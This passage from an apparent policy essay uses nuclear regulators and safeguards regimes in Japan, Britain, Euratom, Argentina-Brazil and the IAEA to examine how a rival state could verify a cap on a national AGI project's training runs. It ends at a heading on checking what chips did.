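Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which has the same initials in English as several other agencies but no connection with the American NRC. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) describes how the Diet kept it away from METI:

- The NRA belongs to the Environment Ministry but makes its own decisions on permits and inspections.
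- The prime minister appoints its chairman and commissioners with the Diet's consent.
- It sends its budget proposal directly to the Finance Ministry, and the promoters of nuclear power have no part in approving it.
- After a five-year transition, its staff could no longer transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy.

The last of these, the "no-return rule", addresses the risk that officials might be judging their next employer. The NRA also took over nuclear security and accounting for nuclear material. Under a new "back-fitting" rule, old reactors had to meet the latest standards before they could restart, so admitting that a standard had been too weak now affected existing plants too.

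The 2016 reviewers judged that the NRA had shown "effective (de facto) independence". They had better evidence than the 2007 team, because they considered how the new regulator had behaved as well as its position in the government.

Monju, one of their examples, is unusually relevant to a national AGI project. It was an experimental fast reactor owned by a state research agency, and the science ministry was responsible for both. After the agency repeatedly broke safety rules, the NRA recommended that the ministry find another operator or fundamentally rethink the project. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the NRA had already blocked the reactor's restart, so the ministry couldn't simply carry on. The government couldn't find another operator and decided in December 2016 to scrap Monju, which had run for only about 250 days in more than twenty years.

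The NRA has also refused a private company. In November 2024 it formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

The NRA isn't fully separate from METI. In late 2022 a campaign group revealed that NRA staff had met METI officials privately several times while METI was planning to let reactors run longer than 60 years. The commissioners approved the matching safety rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against them, said the change was not for the sake of safety.

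Peer review helped Japan, though slowly. Foreign regulators noticed a limit on inspections written into the statute, and their second complaint about it seems to have prompted a change in the law. They were much worse at judging whether officials would stand up to a powerful ministry. The record of what a regulator has refused is better evidence of that, but nobody seems to have asked for it in 2007.

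### Why a civil regulator licenses British warhead factories

Britain makes nuclear warheads at two sites in Berkshire, west of London, both run by the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). AWE designs the warheads and makes many of their components at Aldermaston. It assembles warheads and takes old ones apart at Burghfield, a few miles away.

For decades the British government judged the safety of its own weapons sites. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required nuclear operators to have a licence, but it did not bind the Crown, which in practice meant government departments. Under this arrangement, the weapons site at Aldermaston had to close its plutonium buildings in 1978 after tests found that some workers, including women in the laundry, had inhaled plutonium.

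In 1993 the government handed the running of AWE to a private consortium, which couldn't claim the Crown's immunity. Parliament at first exempted the consortium from licensing, but it would have been hard to justify holding a company working for profit to looser standards at a plutonium plant than at a power station. The government later removed the exemption, and in 1997 the civil Nuclear Installations Inspectorate licensed both sites.

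The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over the inspectorate's work. Parliament made it a public corporation in 2014, separate from both the energy and defence ministries. The Ministry of Defence took AWE back into public ownership in 2021, but the licences stayed in force. So a civil regulator now licenses a company owned by the ministry that needs its warheads and is its only important customer. A licensed national AGI project would have much the same arrangement.

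### What ONR can stop at Aldermaston and Burghfield

A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. AWE has to prepare a written safety case for its hazardous work, keep to the limits in it, and review it regularly. ONR's inspectors can enter the sites, see documents and question staff. They can also set hold points, so that AWE needs their consent before it starts up a new plant. Under condition 31, ONR can order AWE to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site, a power the DNFSB never had.

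The Ministry of Defence keeps some of the most sensitive subjects for its own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), including the safety of the warhead's design, the road convoys that carry warheads, and the reactors on navy submarines. ONR can ask whether AWE can assemble a warhead safely in a particular building, but it can't demand a different warhead. The American committee that recommended outside regulation in 1995 wanted a similar division of responsibilities.

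DNSR is separate from the officials who buy and operate the weapons, but it is part of their ministry. Ministers can also give ONR directions on national security grounds. Britain therefore has outside regulation at the factories and a form of self-regulation for the weapons.

ONR does use its powers. In June 2017 an electrical flash at Aldermaston nearly injured a worker. ONR prosecuted AWE, which pleaded guilty and was fined £1 million in November 2018. The case shows that a weapons maker can appear in an ordinary criminal court without revealing secrets. It was a fairly easy test, though, because the accident was electrical and could have happened in any factory. The fine would also mean less now that AWE is publicly owned.

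An earlier case involved weapons work more directly. In 2012 AWE found corroded steel in the structure of an Aldermaston building where it handled uranium components. AWE stopped normal work there, and ONR served a legal notice requiring it to fix the problem. Britain kept a nuclear-armed submarine at sea throughout.

Britain has licensed its weapons sites for almost thirty years, which makes the DNFSB's warning about dangerous delays look less convincing. But Britain already had its warheads, so a pause in making components did little immediate harm. The leaders of an AGI project might feel they were in a race, and would probably resist a pause of the same length much more strongly.

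### The 2025 plan to merge the two regulators

In 2025 the British government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review civil and defence nuclear regulation. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published that November, criticised the "paralysing effects of fragmented and duplicative oversight". It proposed moving the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Until then, ONR would normally act as lead regulator on projects that had to satisfy several agencies. A new Commission on Nuclear Regulation would make the final decision on major questions, after hearing the arguments in public where national security allowed.

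The merger could give an outside body responsibility for the defence work that the ministry still regulates itself. That would go further than the American reformers of the 1990s proposed. But the taskforce mainly wanted to save time and money. World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* lists a "quicker and cheaper renewal of the nuclear deterrent" among the expected gains. If ministers filled the new commission with people who put delivery first, it could also weaken ONR, which now makes its own decisions.

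ONR (2025) welcomed the taskforce's findings and included "maintaining a nuclear deterrent" among the national priorities it understood. A regulator can understand why the government wants something and still refuse to allow it, but the AEC's commissioners also understood national priorities when they approved the Michigan breeder.

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle within days. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The lead-regulator arrangement came first, but in March 2026 ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* still listed DNSR as a separate regulator working with ONR.

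### Safe warheads and counted warheads

Britain's experience answers one of the main American objections, because it shows that a secret weapons programme can survive a civil regulator with the power to inspect it, stop work there and take the operator to court. Japan's experience suggests that legal separation may achieve little if officials share a minister and a career path with the people they regulate.

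Neither regulator was checking a weapons limit on behalf of a foreign government. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many were ready for use. ONR's inspectors still visited Burghfield, where AWE assembles the warheads. They may have had a fair idea of how much work was being done there, but their job was to decide whether it was safe, and secrecy law would have stopped them from sharing what they knew about the amount with the Russian government.

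## When other states rely on national nuclear inspectors

Foreign governments use the work of national nuclear inspectors only after somebody else has checked it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to make a bomb. Each of these states keeps accounts of its own material, and the IAEA verifies those accounts.

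### What the standard agreement asks of a state

IAEA members negotiated INFCIRC/153, a model safeguards agreement, in 1970 and 1971. According to an IAEA article on its origins, a national organisation in each state was supposed to "lay the foundations for international safeguards". Under paragraph 7 of the agreement, the state must run a system that accounts for all the nuclear material the agreement covers. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings and must make independent measurements and observations.

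This rule doesn't depend on how much other countries trust the state. The IAEA agreement with Iran contains it almost word for word. But the IAEA can vary the amount of inspection according to how well the national system works. One criterion, in paragraph 81, is how independent plant operators are from the people who keep the national accounts of nuclear material. A government that runs its own reactors can therefore earn lighter inspection by separating its accountants from its reactor managers, but it can't replace the IAEA's measurements with its own.

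### From a plant's records to an international conclusion

Suppose a state has a factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. The operator divides the site into areas and measures the plutonium that enters and leaves each one. It also counts its whole stock at regular intervals. The national authority collects these records, checks them and reports the results to the IAEA.

IAEA inspectors then visit the factory. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count items such as fuel rods and containers of powder, measure some of them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has opened or moved a container between visits.

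The IAEA then calculates the "material unaccounted for", the difference between the stock in the books and the stock in the building. If the factory began the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, received 500 kg and shipped 480 kg, the books should show 1,020 kg. If the count finds only 1,017 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That may be harmless, because scales and chemical tests are never exact. The gap is consistent with no loss if the measurements could be wrong by 5 kg overall, but somebody has to explain it if they could be wrong by only 1 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

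This sum would not expose an operator who lied about the count. If an operator emptied ten of 100 containers and recorded them as full, the books would still balance. But if inspectors measured 20 of the 100 containers, chosen at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty one. A national inspector could make the same measurements, but a foreign government would then have to trust that inspector to report an empty container.

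Accounting becomes less useful as plants get bigger. At a factory that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA has to rely more on seals and cameras there.

If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, the Board can report this to the UN Security Council. The IAEA doesn't have to prove diversion first, so a state can't protect itself simply by making sure there is too little evidence of it.

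The inspected state also has some protection. It can object to particular inspectors and ask the IAEA to study its most sensitive plant designs on site instead of taking copies away. The IAEA must keep most of what it learns confidential. A rival state sees the IAEA's conclusion but not the accounts behind it, so it has to trust the IAEA instead of the inspected state.

### Sites that Iraq and North Korea did not declare

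The IAEA acknowledges that its safeguards used to focus mainly on the material and activities that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been trying to develop a bomb at both declared and undeclared sites, despite having a standard safeguards agreement. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, writes that Iraq might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the program.

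The IAEA did better in North Korea, where it began checking the country's first declaration in 1992. North Korea claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples that inspectors wiped from equipment at the reprocessing plant suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite pictures also indicated that a two-storey building now had only one storey. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. Independent measurements had allowed the IAEA to expose a false account, but the agency couldn't make North Korea correct it.

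In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Even so, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 states that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For others, it had not finished its evaluation or could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

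The United States, China and the three other nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises don't have to accept these checks, though they voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civil sites. The countries most likely to run a national AGI project have therefore never let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, least of all the material in their weapons programmes.

### Euratom and the objection to self-inspection

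In Europe, the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, provides a layer of inspection between the state and the IAEA. Six countries signed the treaty creating it in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, so no single government can order them to be lenient with its plants. They inspect civil nuclear material throughout the European Union, including in France, but have no authority over material for French nuclear weapons.

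Euratom's experience also shows that good inspectors can fall behind the industry they inspect. According to EU Monitor, a 2022 official evaluation found that Euratom's 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed. Rules for AI inspectors would probably go out of date much faster.

In the 1960s, Euratom's members thought its inspections should be enough to satisfy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union objected that this would let a group of American allies inspect themselves. The compromise appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), which covers seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons. Euratom would collect the operators' reports, keep central accounts and send the IAEA monthly updates. The IAEA would verify Euratom's findings with its own measurements, as it did with the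 findings of a single country.

The 1973 agreement gave Euratom considerable deference. It set a normal maximum for IAEA inspections at each plant. IAEA inspectors were to do their routine work by watching Euratom's inspectors whenever that was sufficient. They could do other checks by prior arrangement, or if an urgent and unforeseeable need arose. This kept the IAEA present at inspections, but one measurement could require two inspectors, one to make it and one to watch.

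The two organisations changed this system in April 1992, when they signed the New Partnership Approach. *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* describes the main principle of the approach as "one-job-one-person". One inspector does each task, and both organisations use quality checks so that each can still reach its own conclusions. They also agreed on common inspection methods and instruments.

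The IAEA said it could save money this way "without delegating the inspection activities" essential to its job. That seems a little overstated, because if a Euratom inspector weighs a container, the IAEA relies on Euratom for that weight. Its independence then depends on whether the quality checks can reveal a mistake or a lie.

### How Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals with military governments in the 1970s. Neither built a bomb, but both went on to enrich uranium in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chronologies by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, and Nuclear Engineering International show how gradually they moved towards joint inspection:

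- **1980:** They signed an agreement on the peaceful use of nuclear energy.
- **1985:** They declared together that their nuclear programmes had peaceful purposes.
- **1987:** A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.
- **1988:** An Argentine delegation visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar.
- **November 1990:** They created a common accounting system and agreed to begin reciprocal inspections.
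- **July 1991:** A treaty set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
- **December 1991:** The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards as well.

ABACC carried out its first inspections in 1992, and the Quadripartite Agreement took effect in March 1994.

### Argentine inspectors in Brazilian plants

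ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Argentina therefore doesn't have to rely on a Brazilian regulator's account, because Argentine engineers have inspected the plants themselves. The equivalent under the hypothetical AI agreement would be for Country B's staff to inspect Country A's data centres on behalf of a jointly run agency.

ABACC is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 100 inspectors, 53 from Brazil and 47 from Argentina. ABACC called on 55 of them in 2024. A secretariat of twelve, six from each country, plans and evaluates their work with the help of eleven support staff. A commission of four, two from each country, supervises the secretariat.

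In 2024 the inspectors carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 further visits to check plant designs. They took 1,581 measurements with portable equipment. The secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections at 75 facilities, with 98 inspectors.

The inspectors work part-time for ABACC and mainly for the nuclear industry in their own country. ABACC argues that this makes them better inspectors, which is plausible, since they know how such plants operate. But an Argentine engineer who writes a harsh report on a Brazilian plant may worry about what a Brazilian inspector will write about the engineer's own employer. The two governments also choose the commission's members and nominate the inspectors. If both wanted easier inspections, ABACC would be in a weak position to resist.

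Cross-inspection gives each country some protection against cheating by the other. It gives the rest of the world less protection against the two countries cheating together, but the IAEA provides that protection.

### What the IAEA does with ABACC's work

The Quadripartite Agreement (*1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, Centre for International Law) requires ABACC to send the IAEA monthly updates and a report on every inspection under the agreement. The two organisations take their samples from the same randomly selected items. The IAEA considers ABACC's work when deciding how often to inspect, but it also makes independent measurements, as it does in Europe.

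The agreement's protocol begins with the principle that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach "its own independent conclusions". The 1973 protocol with Euratom had no such statement, and the South American protocol has no clause under which IAEA inspectors work mainly by watching others. The *Annual Report 2018* (2020) from ABACC also describes independence as a requirement of ABACC's mission.

ABACC and the IAEA save money by inspecting jointly and sharing equipment. In 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. It also processed 579 accounting reports that year, which the IAEA would otherwise have had to collect from two national authorities. However, a fault in a shared camera, or tampering with it, could mislead both organisations at once.

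Other countries have accepted the results to some extent. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol, according to NTI. This was a sign of trust, although the agreement gives the IAEA less access than the Additional Protocol does.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Resende, saying it was protecting its technology. The two sides agreed that Brazil could keep the machines covered while inspectors checked the uranium going in and out. Inspectors can often verify nuclear material without learning how a machine works, because they mainly need to know how much material it contains.

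The Quadripartite Agreement also allows special procedures for nuclear material used to power submarines, and Brazil's navy is developing a nuclear-powered one. While the material is in use, the ordinary safeguards don't apply to it. The state must promise not to use it in a bomb and tell the IAEA the total quantity, but doesn't have to reveal classified details. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has a similar exception for military uses it doesn't ban. Such an exception in an AI treaty could make most of the treaty ineffective, since a government might describe much of its national AGI project as military.

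### Inspection and political trust

ABACC is a popular model for other rival states. Kassenova (2017), in *Nuclear Safeguards in Brazil and Argentina*, writes that it has played an "indispensable role" in strengthening confidence that the two countries' programmes are peaceful. That may well be true of the years since ABACC was founded in 1991, but it can't have caused the political change that came before.

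Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed their nuclear agreement the next year, while both still had military governments. Civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Officials from each country then visited the other's most sensitive nuclear plants, years before either had a legal right to inspect them. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug, apparently for a nuclear test.

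Argentina and Brazil also had reasons to create ABACC that had little to do with fear of each other. Both wanted easier access to foreign nuclear technology and considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. A joint agency let them accept full inspection without joining the treaty. Argentina later joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

ABACC probably helped to make the change last. A later government that wanted to restart a secret weapons programme would have had to hide it from the neighbour's inspectors as well as the IAEA's. ABACC also completed its inspection plan for 2024, even though Presidents Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil were openly hostile to each other that year. This was a fairly mild test of the arrangement, because neither country seriously suspected the other of building a bomb.

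Two AI rivals could copy ABACC's structure, but they couldn't expect it to produce the trust that Argentina and Brazil already had. They might learn more from the visits of 1987 and 1988, which needed only an invitation. Hosts could easily stage-manage a visit to a data centre, just as they could at an enrichment plant.

### Why AI is harder to count

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. If someone steals it, the books no longer match the stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted models would find nothing missing. A training run is also hard to check afterwards, because the computation leaves no material to measure.

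AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material. A national authority could record where each chip was and who owned it, and foreign inspectors could check a random sample. The starting point is poor because researchers have yet to trace many frontier AI chips to an owner. Even perfect records would not show whether the chips had trained a legal or an illegal model. Foreign inspectors would need other ways to check that, or would have to accept the national inspector's word for it.

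## Whether a domestic regulator can convince a rival state

Country A could let its own regulator see every chip, log and model without revealing anything to Country B. Suppose it sets up an independent regulator for its AGI project, and the regulator reports that no training run has exceeded the cap. Country B then has to decide how much to trust the report, knowing that Country A wrote the law that created the regulator.

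### How a lie could leak

A government that certifies its own project can lie with the help of a few loyal officials. If it faces an independent regulator, courts, opposition parties and protected whistleblowers, more people have to lie or keep quiet, and some of them would gain by speaking out. That makes lying riskier, so the government has less reason to cheat.

Political scientists have developed this argument furthest for threats of war. *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) models a government that decides whether to threaten force while an opposition party publicly supports or opposes it. The rival state observes both before it responds. In the model, war is less likely than when only the government speaks, because the rival can better judge whether the threat is real.

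The opposition helps because it wants to win the next election. If a war would be unpopular, the opposition gains votes by opposing the threat, which makes bluffing harder. If a war would be popular, the opposition usually supports the government, and support from a party that had reason to find fault is more convincing than the government's own word. Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, tested this on about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that a state that becomes a democracy is a third to a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force. That fits his theory, although democracies might be cautious for other reasons. He also studied four British crises, including Suez in 1956, and found evidence that rival governments paid attention to what the opposition said.

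*Opposition Politics and International Crises* replies to Schultz with a model in which the opposition can do more than send signals, because it controls some political resources and can limit what the government does. In the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, Nunn's speeches showed the Soviet Union that the broad reading was contested, and his party's votes then cut off the money for acting on it.

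Schultz wrote about threats of force, so applying his argument to treaties is an inference. The closest equivalent would be for opposition leaders in Country A to see the secret evidence and publicly endorse the certificate. But to judge a training run, the opposition would need technical facts that the government controls, whereas in a war crisis it mainly needs to know what voters think, which it knows as well as the government does. It also might not want to expose a breach. If both main parties believe the country is in a race, the opposition may attack the government for going too slowly.

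### Who would notice a violation

Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that who discovers a treaty violation depends on whether the victims can easily notice it and whether their own government wants to protect them.

In trade, an exporter notices an illegal import barrier quickly and complains to its government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of human rights abuses also know what happened, but their own government is usually responsible, so campaign groups have to pass the information on. Dai gives the example of Japan, whose first report to the UN Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was too vague to satisfy it. In 1987, twelve Japanese groups obtained the second report before the government submitted it and published their own versions. Governments also report more reliably to the International Labour Organization, where workers and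 employers have seats and can contradict them.

A cap on AI training is more like Dai's nuclear case. A secret training run does not immediately harm anyone who might complain. Some people inside the country may want to reveal a secret weapons programme, but Dai notes that the work is usually classified, and South Africa hid twenty years of nuclear activity from the public. This partly explains, in her view, why states gave the IAEA the job of checking.

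Her comparison with trade suggests that companies in a private AI industry might usefully monitor one another. A company that kept to the cap would have good reason to complain if a competitor released a suspiciously capable model. A national AGI project that had absorbed the country's leading developers would have no domestic competitor to monitor it in this way.

Voters may not help much either. Dai argued in *Why Comply?* (2005) that a government's compliance depends on how much electoral influence the affected groups have and how much they know. In *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006), Dai rejected the assumption that all voters in a democracy gain from compliance. People near the Fernald uranium plant had a strong reason to care about its emissions, but few voters would feel harmed by an oversized training run, and some would welcome the lead it gave their country.

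Courts and whistleblowers do not depend on public opinion in the same way. One engineer with documents can start an investigation, and a judge can order officials to produce more. Both helped to expose the American weapons plants, but they often took years, and Country B might need to know within weeks.

### What the rival cannot observe

Country B can read the law that created Country A's regulator and see who appoints its members and what it publishes, but it can't observe private pressure, such as a minister telephoning the chairman about a delayed model. Even friendly experts have trouble judging how independent a regulator is in practice, as the foreign regulators' 2007 visit to Japan showed. A president may also have the power to dismiss the regulator's members, so a judgement of its independence that is accurate this year may be wrong next year.

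Secrecy also makes domestic checks less convincing. Opposition leaders who receive secret briefings usually can't repeat what they heard. A court may hear the case in private. A whistleblower who follows the official procedure reports to an inspector in Country A, and Country B never learns about the report. If the opposition says nothing after the regulator clears the project, Country B can't tell whether opposition leaders agree, haven't seen the evidence or are keeping quiet out of loyalty.

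Country A could publish more or let foreign inspectors in. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections that reassure a rival can also reveal to it how to attack.

In one model, an arms control deal requires the inspected country to be open enough that its rival would probably catch it cheating, but to keep enough hidden that the rival isn't tempted to use what it learns in an attack or an arms race. If the least openness that would reassure the rival is more than the inspected country can safely allow, no deal is possible. If openness carried no military risk, the two sides could always make a deal, because they could keep adding inspections until cheating was certain to be discovered.

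The openness required depends on how fast a cheater could gain an advantage and how large it would be. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. Under the invented AI agreement, a cheater with a million chips could complete an illegal run in about a month, so the agreement would probably require a lot of openness. More openness is also needed when the banned activity resembles ordinary civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology to control its military ones.

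### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him at the time. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

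This example complicates the earlier suggestion that an AI treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Such a rule would discourage stonewalling, but a state can refuse an inspection for reasons unrelated to cheating.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept them, partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

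Satellites can usually find a large AI data centre if nobody has hidden it, as they could a battleship under construction, but they can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that careful design can reduce the risk of inspections revealing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, but then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles made there.

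Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the races were, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the transparency problem caused. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman answer that politicians oppose inspections largely because the military risk is real.

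Their argument is a particular problem for a national AGI project. They expect inspections to be more dangerous at government sites, particularly military bases and weapons factories, because other secrets are kept there. A private data centre may hold mainly commercial secrets, but a government one could also hold military plans and intelligence. Government ownership therefore makes Country A's own certificate less believable and makes it riskier for Country A to let anyone else check it.

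A domestic regulator avoids the security risk because its findings stay in the country, but for the same reason it offers Country B little reassurance. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and they might worry that it was biased or that spies had joined its staff, as American spies reportedly joined the UN inspectors in Iraq.

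### When the other side is a one-party state

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to reassure both governments. Domestic checks on China's compliance would do little to reassure the United States, because China has no legal opposition that could win power and its courts answer to the Communist Party. Schultz's reasoning about governments that silence their critics applies to China. If a Chinese court and the state media endorsed a compliance certificate, American officials would learn almost nothing, since they would expect the endorsement whether or not the certificate was true.

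China, by contrast, can learn much about the United States from newspapers, lawsuits and congressional hearings. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. A treaty that relied on domestic institutions would repeat this imbalance. Chinese officials might also trust American institutions less than Americans expect, especially if they assume courts everywhere do what the government wants.

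One-party states have some useful domestic monitors. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson et al., 2019) reports a nationwide randomised trial in China in which local governments were more likely to follow central rules when a non-governmental organisation monitored them. According to the UCSB news article *The Real Influencers*, the central government encourages the organisation because it wants to know what local officials are doing about pollution.

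A similar group could help Beijing catch a company or province that hid a training run. It would be much less useful if Beijing had ordered the run. American institutions have a better chance of exposing a deliberate breach by national leaders, though secrecy would make that much harder.

Domestic politics can also affect whether rivals accept inspections. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after social unrest or a change of leader can make an arms agreement possible. Rivals that previously expected deception may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. If she is right, a treaty might become possible when Country B is least sure who controls Country A's regulator.

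### An invented calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a rough idea of how much a regulator's report might sway a rival state. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose Country B starts out 70 per cent confident that Country A is complying. A complying state always gets a clean report. A cheating state sometimes gets one too, and *m* stands for the probability that it does. After a clean report, Country B's confidence is:

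0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × *m*)

If a cheating government certifies itself clean 98 per cent of the time, *m* is 0.98 and Country B's confidence rises only to 70.4 per cent. Country B expected a clean certificate whether or not the government was cheating, so receiving one gives it almost no evidence of compliance.

| Source of the clean report | Chance that a cheater gets one | Country B's confidence |
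|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | 98% | 70.4% |
| Regulator known to be independent, which exposes half of all cheating | 50% | 82% |
| Regulator with a 40% chance of being independent | 78.8% | 75% |
| That doubtful regulator, plus foreign checks that miss 20% of cheating | 15.8% | 94% |
| Self-certification, plus the same foreign checks | 19.6% | 92% |

Country B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the doubtful regulator is really independent, and otherwise treats its report as self-certification. So *m* is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.98, or 0.788. The doubt removes more than half of the benefit, even though the regulator may be just as good. Multiplying 0.788 by the foreign checks' 20 per cent miss rate gives 0.158.

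Once the foreign checks are in place, the doubtful regulator adds less than two percentage points to Country B's confidence. That removes nearly a fifth of the country's remaining doubt, but most of the gain in confidence comes from the foreign checks.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the checks fail independently, meaning that cheating missed by the foreign inspectors is no more likely than other cheating to be missed by the regulator. This is probably too generous, because if Country A hid a data centre from everybody, both could miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, the regulator would catch nothing that the foreign checks had missed, and confidence would be 92 per cent instead of 94. If the foreign checks were weaker than Country B believed and missed half of all cheating, confidence would fall to about 86 per cent, even with independent failures.

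The result also depends on the rival's starting point. A rival that began at 30 per cent would reach only 35 per cent with the doubtful regulator, and 73 per cent with the foreign checks added. The calculation leaves out false alarms, as does Coe and Vaynman's model. Coe and Vaynman warn, however, that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because a compliant state might be punished anyway.

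These numbers could understate the value of a regulator that deters cheating. If Country A's leaders expect the regulator to expose half of all violations, they may decide not to cheat, so Country B should start from a figure higher than 70 per cent. But the regulator can deter them only if they believe it is independent.

A regulator could earn Country B's trust by exposing cheating. By the same arithmetic, such a report would raise Country B's estimate of the probability that the regulator is independent from 40 to 94 per cent. A clean report would lower it slightly, to 36 per cent, because a controlled regulator issues clean reports more often than an independent one. No government will break a treaty just so that its regulator can expose it, but a regulator can also show independence by ruling against the government in lesser cases, as Japan's did when it blocked the Monju reactor. A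 suspicious rival might reply that losing those cases does a government little harm.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Country B would therefore want to do its own checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025) examine how it could. The table follows their estimates of readiness, but its last column is mostly inferred from how each method works.

| Check | Readiness | What Country A would have to provide |
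|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting sites | Possible at once, with access | Entry to sites and ownership records |
| Re-running declared computation | Needs data centres both sides trust | Work records, and secure access to code and data |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Needs research and testing | Permission to install and maintain them |
| Interviews | Nearly ready, but reliability is unclear | Staff who may legally answer questions |
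| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready, but reliability is unclear | Protection from punishment |
| National intelligence | Already in use, but reliability is unclear | Nothing |

Scher and Thiergart think foreign inspectors could start with simple physical checks. The inspectors would visit a data centre, count its AI chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips might eventually report their own location, which would mean fewer visits, but these chips would need better protection against tampering.

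Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is fairly easy to watch. Searching is harder because distributed training lets many smaller sites work as one, which also means inspectors might need to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

Domestic bodies would do much of the routine work. A national authority would keep the chip records that foreign inspectors would sample. It could also require sales reports from companies and give inspectors the legal right to enter private buildings.

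### Checking what the chips did

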